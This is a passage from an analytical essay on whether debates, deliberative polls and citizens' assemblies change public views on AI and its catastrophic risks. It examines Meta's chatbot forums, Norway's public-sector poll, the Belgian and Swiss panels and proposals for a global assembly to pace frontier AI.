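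Other debate organizers are more careful. *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* explains that the Soho Forum, a debate series Epstein directs, counts only people who vote both times. Even then, a listener can cheat by voting first against her real view and then for it. Partly for this reason, Epstein treats any debate won by less than five points as a tie, as he did with 14 of the first 60. He sees the votes mainly as a way to add drama. The Toronto result gives even less reason for confidence, because the organizers didn't say how many people had voted twice.

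### What a net swing hides

Six days after the debate, Munk Debates (2023) posted a news item saying that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. That figure is the net swing, not the share of people who changed sides. In an audience of 1,000 who all voted twice, support for the motion would have fallen from 670 votes to 640 if 30 supporters and no opponents had switched sides, or if 360 supporters and all 330 opponents had. Anywhere from 3% to 69% of the audience could therefore have changed sides.

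Reporters made the same mistake about an earlier Munk debate, in 2018, on whether the future of Western politics was populist. The motion had 28% support before and after, and iNFOnews concluded that no one had changed their mind. With those totals, as many as 56% of the audience could have switched, half in each direction. HuffPost Canada (2018) also reported that the organizers, who were using electronic voting for the first time, had announced the wrong result on stage. The operator had instead displayed the audience's answers about whether they were open to changing their minds.

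In the Harvard survey, 51 of the 89 listeners put the risk at 40% or higher before the talk, and 58 did afterwards. A debate organizer would have reported this as a swing of eight points. That net figure doesn't show that 35 people (39%) changed their answers, including six who became less worried.

A vote for or against a motion is also weak evidence of how likely the voter thinks a disaster is. The Toronto motion set no threshold for how likely a disaster had to be to count as an existential threat. Tegmark put the risk above 10%, while LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. A listener whose estimate fell from 50% to 2% during the debate could reasonably have voted for the motion both times. Another might have stayed at 2% but switched her vote to against because Mitchell convinced her that talk of extinction distracts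 from the harm AI is already doing.

One commenter on von Wendt's post thought LeCun and Mitchell had the better arguments but moved closer to Bengio's view because some of his points were new. The commenter already knew and agreed with most of what LeCun and Mitchell said. Someone like this could become more worried and still vote against the motion. The comment also fits the Harvard pattern, in which people changed their views less when they already knew the arguments.

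Von Wendt suspected that the choice of speakers affected the vote. Mitchell dismissed the risk entirely, which may have made LeCun look like a moderate between her and the other side. Von Wendt called this highly speculative, but if he was right, an organizer could shift the vote by pairing a speaker with a more extreme partner.

The two events differed too much to support the conclusion that audiences become more worried when they hear only the concerned side and slightly less worried when they hear both. They took place nearly three years apart, with different questions and different audiences, and the Toronto swing may not have happened.

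A better comparison would be to repeat the Harvard evening with a skeptic as the guest and the same moderator and survey. If newcomers then lowered their estimates by about 12 points, the gradient would show mainly that people new to a subject follow whoever is speaking. If they moved much less, Soares's arguments would explain more of the original change. The organizers could invite people to an event about AI without naming the guest, then assign them at random to one speaker or the other, so that they couldn't choose which case to hear. Even so, only people willing to spend an evening on AI would come. Deliberative polls recruit random samples to limit this kind of self-selection, and the best of them also add control groups.

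## Deliberative polls on AI

Since 2022, organizers have run at least six deliberative polls on AI, with about 3,750 people taking part in the discussions. Participants changed some of their views about how companies and governments should use AI. But none of the published questions or topic lists mentions extinction or humans losing control of AI, and none asks for the probability of a catastrophe. So nobody knows whether this kind of discussion would make the public more or less worried about catastrophic risk.

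### How a deliberative poll works

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes each step of a forum on chatbots that Meta sponsored in October 2023. The organizers turned a broad question about what principles should guide how chatbots deal with users into 38 proposals. Each came with background information and arguments for and against, and an advisory committee vetted the material. The polling company YouGov then surveyed more than 16,000 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and asked whether they would be willing to take part. It invited some of the volunteers to the forum and put the other volunteers in a control group that would only answer the surveys.

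Over a weekend, participants alternated between small video discussions and sessions with panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Software ran the small groups by managing the speaking queue, prompting people who had said little, stepping in when someone was rude and moving the group on to the next proposal. Near the end of each discussion, the group wrote questions for the experts. Afterwards, everyone retook the original survey.

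Each participant fills in a questionnaire alone before and after deliberating, and the groups don't vote on the proposals or write a joint statement. This reduces the pressure to go along with others and lets researchers compare each person's answers. Researchers then subtract any change in the control group. If participants' support for a proposal rises by 1.0 on a ten-point scale and the control group's rises by 0.4, the estimated effect of deliberation is 0.6.

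### The record on other subjects

James Fishkin began developing the method in the late 1980s and ran the first deliberative poll, on crime, in the United Kingdom in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). The share of participants who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. Electricity companies in Texas later ran eight polls of their customers, and the average share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%.

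America in One Room is the best-known test of whether deliberative polling reduces political polarization. In September 2019, the organizers brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend to discuss five issues, including immigration and health care. A control group answered the same survey questions. Fishkin and three colleagues reported in 2021 that Republicans and Democrats had moved closer together on policy and felt more warmly toward each other. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%.

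About a year later, the participants' voting still differed from the control group's. That suggests the weekend had some lasting effect, although people can vote differently without keeping the policy views they held when it ended. A later poll in the series, on voting rules and other democratic reforms, also found many shifts toward agreement between the parties, according to *Science and Technology* from CDDRL, the Stanford center that houses Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

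Like-minded groups, such as Sunstein's in Colorado, tend to become more extreme, but a deliberative poll mixes people with different views. In 2022, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and two colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls, covering 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue. They found that groups did not regularly move toward an extreme, become uniform in their views or adopt those of their more advantaged members.

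### The main criticisms

Critics have long objected that people who agree to spend a weekend discussing public policy are unusual. Organizers reply that they compare participants with the wider population and give more weight to underrepresented groups. This works for age or education, but less well for curiosity or willingness to reconsider, which official statistics don't record.

It is also hard to tell which part of a deliberative poll changes people's minds. Participants read a briefing, talk to strangers, listen to experts and may follow the news more closely because they know the event is coming. An experiment in New Haven, published in 2010, separated the discussion from some of these influences. Participants discussed airport expansion and the sharing of tax revenue in random order, and researchers surveyed them between the two. The discussions changed opinions, mainly about revenue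 sharing, which few people had thought about before. If the same pattern holds for AI, discussion should change views on obscure questions, such as how to audit an algorithm, more than views on whether AI is dangerous, since many people already have an opinion on that.

Much of the favorable evidence on deliberation comes from in-person events, while most of the AI polls took place online. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* concludes that well-organized, moderated discussion among diverse people appears to reduce polarization, but notes that the supporting results come from face-to-face meetings. Fishkin or his Stanford colleagues helped run all six AI polls and wrote many of the studies that defend the method, so there is little independent evidence.

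### Norway's poll on AI in public services

The clearest results on AI come from two events in Norway in June and September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, report on 118 people who deliberated and 89 in a control group. Respondents rated their support for the government using AI to decide which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, where to settle refugees and whom to release on parole, on a scale from 1 (very strong opposition) to 7 (very strong support).

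| Use of AI | Deliberators, before | Deliberators, after | Controls, before | Controls, after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 | +0.85 |
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 | +0.94 |
| Parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 | +1.00 |

The estimated effects come from the researchers' statistical model, so they differ slightly from simple subtraction. (One of the study's tables appears to swap the headings for refugees and parole, but the averages show which is which.)

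These are large changes for a single day. The average participant went from leaning against using AI for parole to leaning in favor, while the control group barely changed. But the typical answer afterwards was only "support somewhat", and parole remained the least popular of the three uses.

Participants also rated their knowledge of AI about 0.4 points higher afterwards on a five-point scale, while the control group's average hardly changed. The summary in the journal AI & Society presents this as experimental evidence for a link between knowledge and support. The experiment shows that the event raised both, but not that knowledge raised support. People may have become more favorable because they trusted the experts, or because others in their group sounded relaxed about AI. Because participants rated their own knowledge, someone who came away with a confident misunderstanding would also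 have counted as better informed.

The researchers invited 24,001 randomly chosen people and recruited 207, less than 1%. About 61% of participants had higher education, compared with 37% of everyone invited. Weighting the answers to match the population on age, sex and county barely changed the results, but the weights did not correct for education.

### Meta's forum on chatbots

Meta's 2023 forum was much larger, with 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls, and most of its effects were smaller. Participants rated most proposals from 0 to 10. On using people's past conversations without telling them, support fell in all four countries:

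| Country | Change among participants | Change among controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

In Germany, the control group, which held no discussions, showed about half the fall seen among participants, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Without a control group, the German result would have looked almost as strong as the Brazilian one.

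Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 questions in each country, for a total of 144 comparisons. Thirty differences were statistically significant, including 11 in Spain but only four in the United States. If deliberation had no effect, about seven would probably have been significant by chance, so the forum did change some opinions. In most comparisons, however, the change among participants did not differ significantly from the change among controls.

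The control group was also an imperfect match for the participants. About 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey. Giving up a weekend takes more commitment than answering a questionnaire, so participants were probably more interested in the subject than the controls were. In Germany, the two groups' ratings differed significantly on 13 of the 36 questions before the forum, though by about one point at most.

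The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by four to nine percentage points, reaching 54% in the United States and 82% in Brazil. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said the shift "underscores the value of informed discussion in shaping public opinion". But Chang and colleagues give no matching figures for the control group. Participants could have come to see AI more favorably simply by using it more during those weeks, and the share who had tried a chatbot rose by seven to 12 points.

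#### What Meta asked

The proposals covered 12 topics:

- whether chatbots should tell users they are talking to a bot
- which sources chatbots should use
- whose perspectives they should draw on
- whether they should use past conversations
- whether they should use people's other online activity
- how predictable they should be
- whether they may discuss offensive topics
- whether they may discuss matters outside their intended use
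- how humanlike they should be
- whether they may respond to emotional cues and use conversational tactics
- whether people may have romantic relationships with them
- whether people may use them to help with human relationships

Participants also said whether they agreed with eight general statements. Five were about harms or faults: wrong answers, loss of privacy, bias, false news and students losing the ability to think critically. The other three were about efficiency, creativity and loneliness. Five factual questions tested whether people understood how chatbots work and what their limitations are. The largest gain was in Germany, where the share who knew what an AI "hallucination" is rose from 40% to 60%.

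A participant could have become much more or less afraid of extinction over the weekend without changing a single answer.

### Later polls on AI agents, false information and state law

Meta held another forum in October 2024, on AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports a sample of 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The control group had 1,033 people, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Participants wanted agents to be open about what they were doing and to ask before remembering personal preferences. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that fewer participants agreed afterwards that proactive agents are intrusive, and that in several countries many more saw benefits in AI. The summary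 does not report how much of this change remained after subtracting the control group's.

In November 2025, Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined a forum on the same subject with 503 people in the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* says that participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if a person had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent and would rather tell it about their culture than have it guess from their location or language. Neither account gives before-and-after figures, so it is unclear whether deliberation produced these views or people already held them.

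Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs sponsored a poll in March 2024 on using AI against false information. The 447 participants considered whether to strengthen government supervision of large platforms or the platforms' own rules. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* lists the other three questions, which were about how platforms should use AI to analyze threats, help users and improve standards.

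The poll closest to current American lawmaking took place in October 2025. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law, with control groups of 273 and 67. The law covers software that makes predictions and decisions about people, so participants discussed its use in workplaces, health care and housing, along with consumer rights and the legal duties of companies that build or use it. They did not focus on generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. The lab's summary does not report the size of any change in opinion. Percentages for the Colorado group have a margin of error of about 14 points, so only a large change there would be convincing.

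| Poll | Deliberators | Controls | Subject | Reported effect of deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2022 | 118 | 89 | AI in three public services | Support up 0.85 to 1.00 on a seven-point scale |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 | 1,108 | Chatbot behavior | 30 of 144 comparisons significant, the largest 1.15 on a ten-point scale |
| Taiwan, 2024 | 447 | Not stated | AI and false information | Not stated |
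| Meta, 2024 | 887 | 1,033 | Behavior of AI agents | Direction of changes only |
| United States and Colorado, 2025 | 202 and 52 | 273 and 67 | Software that makes decisions about people | Not stated |
| Six companies, 2025 | 503 | Not stated | Uses and limits of AI agents | Not stated |

AI companies have sponsored other public exercises. Malkin and Alnemr, in *Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects*, examine projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's project, which was not a deliberative poll, involved about 1,000 people who helped draft principles for AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*.

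### How the agenda and briefing shape the results

A poll can detect changes of opinion only on the questions its designers include. Participants in Meta's forums could have raised AI takeover in their small groups or with the experts, but the published proposals gave them no way to register a view on it. None of the 2023 proposals offered the option of developing chatbots more slowly, either. A company can sensibly ask about product features, because it can act on the answers, but the results show only what people think about the choices the company gave them.

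Outside review only partly solves this problem. Academics and nonprofits such as the Center for Democracy and Technology checked that the briefing for the 2025 forum on agents was accurate and balanced. Reviewers can spot a one-sided argument about whether an agent should make payments, but they are less likely to add a topic to an agenda the sponsors have already settled.

The details of a proposal can also affect support more than deliberation does. After Meta's 2023 forum, 34% of American participants favored letting chatbots use past conversations if the user had not been told, and 75% favored it if the user had. That is a difference of about 40 points, whereas a weekend of deliberation had moved support for the first version by ten. Participants were right to treat the two proposals differently, but a sponsor who published only the second result could truthfully say that three quarters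 of the public approved of chatbots using past conversations.

A briefing also influences participants more subtly, by suggesting what to compare AI with. Participants in a poll on hiring might reasonably become more favorable to hiring algorithms if they read that human recruiters often favor people like themselves and that an algorithm did so less often. They might reasonably become less favorable if they instead read about an algorithm that rejected qualified older applicants without anyone noticing. Both briefings could be accurate and include arguments on the other side.

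Participants wouldn't learn much about extinction risk from discussing fairer hiring software or Norway's parole question. Fairer hiring software is about as likely to exist whether or not advanced AI eventually causes a catastrophe, so under Bayes' rule, learning about it should barely change a person's estimate of the risk. The same goes for the parole question, since a person can consistently want AI to advise parole boards next year and believe that much more capable systems might kill everyone.

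Even a general question about whether AI is good or bad can't substitute for a question about catastrophe. The concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration thought people were more likely to thrive alongside widely used AI than to suffer an existential catastrophe, so many of them could honestly have told a pollster that they expected AI to have a positive impact.

### A survey with arguments but no discussion

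The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives people briefings and opposing arguments without having them meet. In July and August 2025, it surveyed 1,202 American adults for about 20 minutes each. According to its report, *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, experts from each side reviewed the material to make sure it was balanced and contained the strongest arguments.

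Respondents considered six proposals, and majorities of both Republicans and Democrats supported each one. Overall, 79% supported testing AI programs that make important decisions about people before anyone uses them, 78% supported auditing those already in use, and 74% supported making companies tell the government how they trained their AI. About 80% wanted labels on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio and video, and the same share wanted to ban them from campaign advertisements. Seventy-four percent favored working toward an international ban on weapons that choose when to fire without a human decision.

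In the Program for Public Consultation's questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, respondents read five arguments for advance testing and five against, in alternating order, before deciding on it. Between 77% and 84% found each argument for testing convincing, compared with 59% to 69% for each argument against it. At least four in ten must therefore have found both the first argument for testing and the first argument against it convincing. Many people evidently saw merit on both sides and still had a clear preference.

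The survey can't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind, because respondents gave their opinion of each proposal only after reading the arguments. The University of Maryland reports that support for advance testing was almost the same a year earlier, at 81% in 2024. This suggests that a year of news about AI made almost no difference.

The order and framing may have increased support for the proposals. The argument in favor always came first, and the neutral description of advance testing compared it to the tests the government requires for new drugs. Most Americans are used to drug testing, so the comparison makes the idea sound ordinary. An opponent might have preferred a comparison with ordinary software, which companies release without a license.

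This survey comes closer to catastrophe than any published material from the deliberative polls. Respondents read in the introduction that some experts fear highly autonomous AI could become "uncontrollable by humans" and cause massive harm, while others think this fear is exaggerated. They also read that the survey would return to long-term concerns later. The only later item that comes near those concerns is on autonomous weapons, and its arguments are about civilian deaths and military advantage. Respondents were never asked whether they believed the experts who worry about losing control, or how likely they thought a loss of control was.

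### Asking the public about catastrophe

Ordinary opinion polls cover the subject more directly than deliberative polls do. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Such polls record what people think before anyone has shown them the best arguments on each side.

If organizers did hold a deliberative poll on catastrophic risk, the participants would probably change their estimates more than the experts in the 2023 collaboration did. Few members of the public have a professional stake in the answer, and most would be hearing the main arguments for the first time, like the newcomers at Harvard. The direction of the change is much harder to predict, and could depend on whether the briefing opened with past technologies that caused no such disaster or with animals that went extinct after meeting a more intelligent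 species.

People on opposing sides could write the briefing together to reduce this problem. A 2024 poll on SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety requirements for developers of large AI models, offers a small precedent. Critics had complained about the wording of earlier polls that showed strong support for the bill. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which conducted polls on the bill, then drafted new questions with an economist who opposed it. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that more than six in ten California voters still supported the bill. Because an opponent had helped write the questions, critics could no longer easily blame the result on the wording.

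Agreeing on how people should state a probability would be harder. The public gave lower probabilities when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds instead of percentages, and that drop could be far larger than any effect of a weekend's discussion. Organizers could randomly assign half the participants and half the controls to each format, then see whether deliberation moved answers in the same direction in both. They could also ask separately about policies for preventing a catastrophe, since people might agree on those while their probabilities remained far apart. Members of a citizens' assembly write their own recommendations, which gives them more room to raise dangers that the organizers left off the agenda.

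## Citizens' assemblies and panels on AI

Since 2023, groups chosen by lot have discussed AI in Britain, Belgium and Switzerland, and in 2026 California held a consultation open to all its residents. None of these groups appears to have estimated the chance of a catastrophe. Their recommendations are mostly about jobs, education, false information and who should be responsible for AI.

### Who took part and what they recommended

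In November 2023, the People's Panel on AI spent the week of the UK government's AI Safety Summit attending events that ran alongside it. *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023), by HVM, the firm that led the discussions, describes a plan for the Sortition Foundation to select 12 members of the public at random. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023), by Connected by Data, the nonprofit that organized the panel, reports that on one day members heard talks about the future of work, watched recordings of the summit's closing session and listened to experts. Members probably heard something about catastrophic risk, because the summit was about the safety of the most advanced models.

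*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reports that the members' first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens. They also wanted future public involvement to deal with values as well as technology (Connected by Data, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, 2023). People might want a global body because they fear extinction or because they worry that companies will move to whichever country has the weakest privacy laws, so the recommendation doesn't show how large the members thought the risk of catastrophe was.

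Belgium organized a longer process in early 2024, while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. The Belgian presidency's 2024 report on the panel, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, explains that the organizers mailed 16,200 invitations and received 1,170 positive replies. They drew 60 of these volunteers by lot, balancing the group by region, sex and social background but including extra people aged 16 to 24. The members met for three weekends and received €320 each. They saw demonstrations of 15 uses of AI and then questioned experts. Petit and Oleart, who observed the panel, report in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) that more than 40 experts took part.

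The members agreed on nine messages. They wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, several competing European AI companies, and people involved throughout any important decision that uses AI. One member's poem compared AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom. The panel cited international agreements on nuclear weapons as a precedent for global agreements on AI, but the agreements it asked for were about ethics, climate and social justice. When the members wrote about losing control, they meant Europe's control over which AI products companies develop.

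In November 2025, 40 people met for four days at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists their 20 proposals, which include a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. Before the assembly, the organizers surveyed 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% were as concerned about job losses. Yet the assembly made four proposals about work and none about uncontrollable AI. It came closest in its preamble, where it asked for limits on AI systems' capacity to make decisions on their own.

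The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) invited every resident, rather than a group chosen by lottery, to answer questions about AI, work and the economy and to suggest what the state should do. A smaller group that reflected the state's workforce would then discuss the ideas live. The questionnaire was open from May 7 to July 2, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026), and the governor announced a report in October.

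According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the three themes with the most support were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. None of these is specifically about jobs, so participants evidently went beyond the question when they could write their own answers. Because participants chose to respond, their priorities may not be those of Californians in general.

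| Group | Selection | Time | Experts | Closest it came to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel, 2023 | 12 by lot | About a week | Talks and an expert panel | Recordings from a summit on advanced AI |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 by lot from 1,170 volunteers | Three weekends | More than 40 | Comparison with nuclear weapons agreements |
| Switzerland, 2025 | 40 by weighted lot from 177 volunteers | Four days | An AI professor, two members of parliament and others | Call to limit AI's autonomous decisions |
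| California, 2026 | Open to all, then a smaller selected group | Eight-week questionnaire, then discussions | Not stated | Call for rules on safe use |

### Why recommendations say little about changed minds

Beliefs are hard to infer from an agreed text, and the 20 Swiss proposals fit three explanations. The members may have stopped worrying about uncontrollable AI after hearing the experts. They may have stayed worried but thought a small country could do little about it. Or they may have found it easier to write proposals about cybercrime.

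Votes on a text don't solve this problem. The Belgian organizers asked members whether they agreed to include each message in the final report, and nearly all of them did. One member agreed with the message about human involvement but abstained because he felt unable to contribute much to the debate. Others could have only half believed a message and still voted for it because their group had worked hard on it.

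Belgium did also survey the members individually, at the start and end of the panel. They rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI will have a major impact on my daily life | 4.5 | 4.6 |

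These are large changes, and the one on employment is surprising. The panel warned in its message on work of rising unemployment and a threat to many professions, yet its members had become much less worried about jobs. Perhaps they thought that if governments followed the panel's advice, they could manage the danger.

The organizers concluded that the figures "clearly confirm the transformative nature of citizen panels", though they said the results applied only to this panel. The study had no control group, and the European Parliament held its final debate on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, between the two surveys. Members might have worried less because they expected the law to protect them.

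The choice of speakers may also partly explain the fall in worry. Petit and Oleart report that the organizers were concerned about how critical the members had been in the early sessions, and changed the speakers for the last session to "re-balance" this. None of the statements mentioned catastrophe.

Assemblies could easily form a control group from the volunteers who weren't chosen in the lottery. Belgium had about 1,100 of them, and Switzerland had 137, who had already filled in the same questionnaire as the members. The Swiss members' view of AI became significantly more favorable, according to their exit survey. A second questionnaire for the other volunteers could have shown whether theirs did too. Researchers would have to adjust for the weights in the lottery, and with only 40 members they could detect only fairly large effects, but they would still learn much more than from the members'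 answers alone.

Citizens who control their panel's agenda won't necessarily discuss the worst outcomes of AI. Tim Davies of Connected by Data attended the event where the Belgian panel's members presented their results. In *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*, he recalls one presenter explaining that the panel had decided not to look deeply into military AI, partly "because as citizens we are against war". Members of an assembly may likewise avoid discussing extinction because it is unpleasant or because everyone is already against it.

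### A global assembly to set the pace of AI

In 2026 some supporters of assemblies proposed giving them a much larger role. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of automated AI development. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of several rival companies said they backed the idea.

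Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, thinks AI companies cannot slow down by themselves. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), which she wrote with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and governments. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang 2023) had already made a case for governing AI through randomly chosen citizens.

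Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but more certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have the stag, and leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay. In the AI race, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make advanced AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. If the comparison is right, the United States and China would each slow down without being forced to, as long as each was confident that the other was doing the same.

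The comparison holds only if each side thinks racing is dangerous enough to make a shared slowdown preferable. Suppose a government values a safe lead over its rivals at 100, a shared slowdown at 80 and a catastrophe at −1,000, and believes the slowdown would remove the risk. If it puts the chance that racing causes a catastrophe at 20%, as the median concerned participant did at the end of the 2023 collaboration, racing has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000, or −120, so it would prefer the shared slowdown. At the skeptics' 0.12%, the expected value of racing is about 99, so the government would race even if it trusted its rivals completely. The two choices are equally good at a risk of about 1.8%.

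An assembly could therefore help governments trust one another if they already fear a catastrophe. It would help less with a skeptical government, unless its verdict raised that government's estimate of the risk or made racing politically damaging.

Landemore and Tang argue that trust requires both verification and a witness every side finds credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. But the companies would engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds, which wouldn't reassure a rival government. An assembly would be harder to accuse of serving one company or country. Its members would still depend on evaluators for the facts, so an assembly might be more useful if it could choose the evaluators or set the thresholds itself.

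#### Starting online or starting locally

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month before her article with Tang, describes a three-stage process. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. This could produce a draft set of principles within months. People would then test and revise the draft in large online discussions. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the draft. Landemore expects the result to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which courts can't enforce but governments face consequences for ignoring.

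The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with Connected by Data as its interim secretariat, also wants to link local and global discussion but puts more emphasis on communities. In September 2026 it was designing a toolkit for community assemblies and had already sent recommendations for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum the General Assembly set up in 2025.

Many local assemblies could also provide better evidence about beliefs than a single global one. If they all used the same questionnaire, researchers could randomly assign some to hear the skeptics' case first and others to hear the case for concern first, then measure how much the order affected members' conclusions.

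### Values and probabilities

Other supporters want assemblies to have a narrower role, with citizens deciding what society values and how much risk it should accept, while specialists estimate how likely an accident is and work out why a system failed. There would be no time to convene an assembly in an emergency, so citizens would set limits in advance on what officials may do. An assembly could later review whether officials kept to them.

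The Belgian panel's message on deepfakes is a good example of what citizens can contribute. Members were surprised to learn that the AI Act treated deepfakes as low risk, and they asked the EU to reclassify them as high risk. They could judge without a technical forecast how bad it is for people when nobody can trust a picture or a recording.

The division is harder to apply to existential catastrophe. Suppose an assembly decides to accept at most a 1% chance of one by 2100. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration would say that the world is well within this limit, and the concerned participants would say that the risk is about 20 times too high. Governments would still face the same dispute as before.

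It would be more useful to ask the assembly what governments should do while experts disagree. Its members could decide whether companies must show that their systems are safe or regulators must show that they are dangerous, and how many experts must be worried to justify a delay. These are questions of value, which experts have no special claim to answer. Organizers should still ask each member privately how likely a catastrophe is, because a member who thinks one is impossible may vote for a strict limit assuming that the limit will never affect anything.

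### Objections and replies

Many people doubt that citizens can learn enough about AI in a few weekends. Jonathan Moskovic, who sat on the Belgian panel's oversight committee, told Democracy Technologies (2024) that a democracy should never treat a subject as too difficult for ordinary people to help decide. The article cites public deliberations on soil quality in Ireland and on mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment, in Australia. These precedents suggest that citizens can judge whether a policy is acceptable, but they are less relevant to estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, where experts' estimates can differ by a factor of more than 100. A newcomer who listens for a few days to experts with high and low estimates is unlikely to work out who is right.

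Petit and Oleart are more concerned about who frames the discussion. The Belgian organizers asked how AI should develop in Europe, which left little room to ask whether it should. The experts came mainly from universities, consulting and business, and Petit and Oleart saw no trade unions or critical digital rights groups among them. They also describe a moderator cutting off a member who had asked why Ukraine kept coming up in a discussion of military AI but Israel's use of AI in Gaza did not. They call the panel "citizenwashing", meaning that it made existing policy look as if the public had chosen it.

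The organizers had tried not to steer how members thought about AI. They gave no opening lecture on what AI is, started from what members already thought, and let members choose the themes. So members' first impressions came largely from the product demonstrations and from a list of books, films and series that included *Black Mirror* and a book by Microsoft's president. A briefing prepared and agreed on by people from opposing camps would probably have given them a better start.

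The charge of citizenwashing is only partly convincing. The members supported more investment in European AI, as the EU already did, but they also called monopolies in AI unsustainable, suggested taxing profits from AI and criticized the AI Act's treatment of deepfakes. Petit and Oleart write as critics of how the EU uses such panels, while the organizers defend it. They even disagree about whether an experiment with AI transcription at the panel worked.

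Whoever pays for an assembly, or supplies its technology, may also try to control it. Landemore's first stage is especially vulnerable because it would run on the chatbots of the companies whose conduct is in question. She accepts that the models are not neutral, but replies that several models from different companies could leave a record of their disagreements, that people would revise the draft in the later stages, and that the UN could make sure the companies didn't own the result. These safeguards would come too late if governments adopted the first draft and never got to the later stages.

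The California Legislature's *AB 2103*, a bill about the state's consultation program, would keep outside funders from choosing topics or taking part in deliberations, but the state could still choose topics that suit it. Open consultations also have to keep out fake participants. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), whose California office helps to run the program, argues that the case for AI-assisted consultation fails if the contributions don't reflect real people's views. A lottery offers some protection when organizers write to postal addresses and then meet the members in person, as the Belgian and Swiss organizers did.

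Assemblies are also slow. Belgium took more than four months from sending invitations to presenting results, and California took about five months from opening its questionnaire to announcing a report. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* suggests that this can be an advantage, because deliberation may slow decisions just enough to make them legitimate and safe. But if companies keep building more powerful systems while an assembly meets, the delay could leave people with less protection. Landemore's quick online draft is one answer to this. Assemblies could also decide in advance which test results should trigger a pause, so that officials can act on the day the results arrive.

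## Which features of a format improve group judgment

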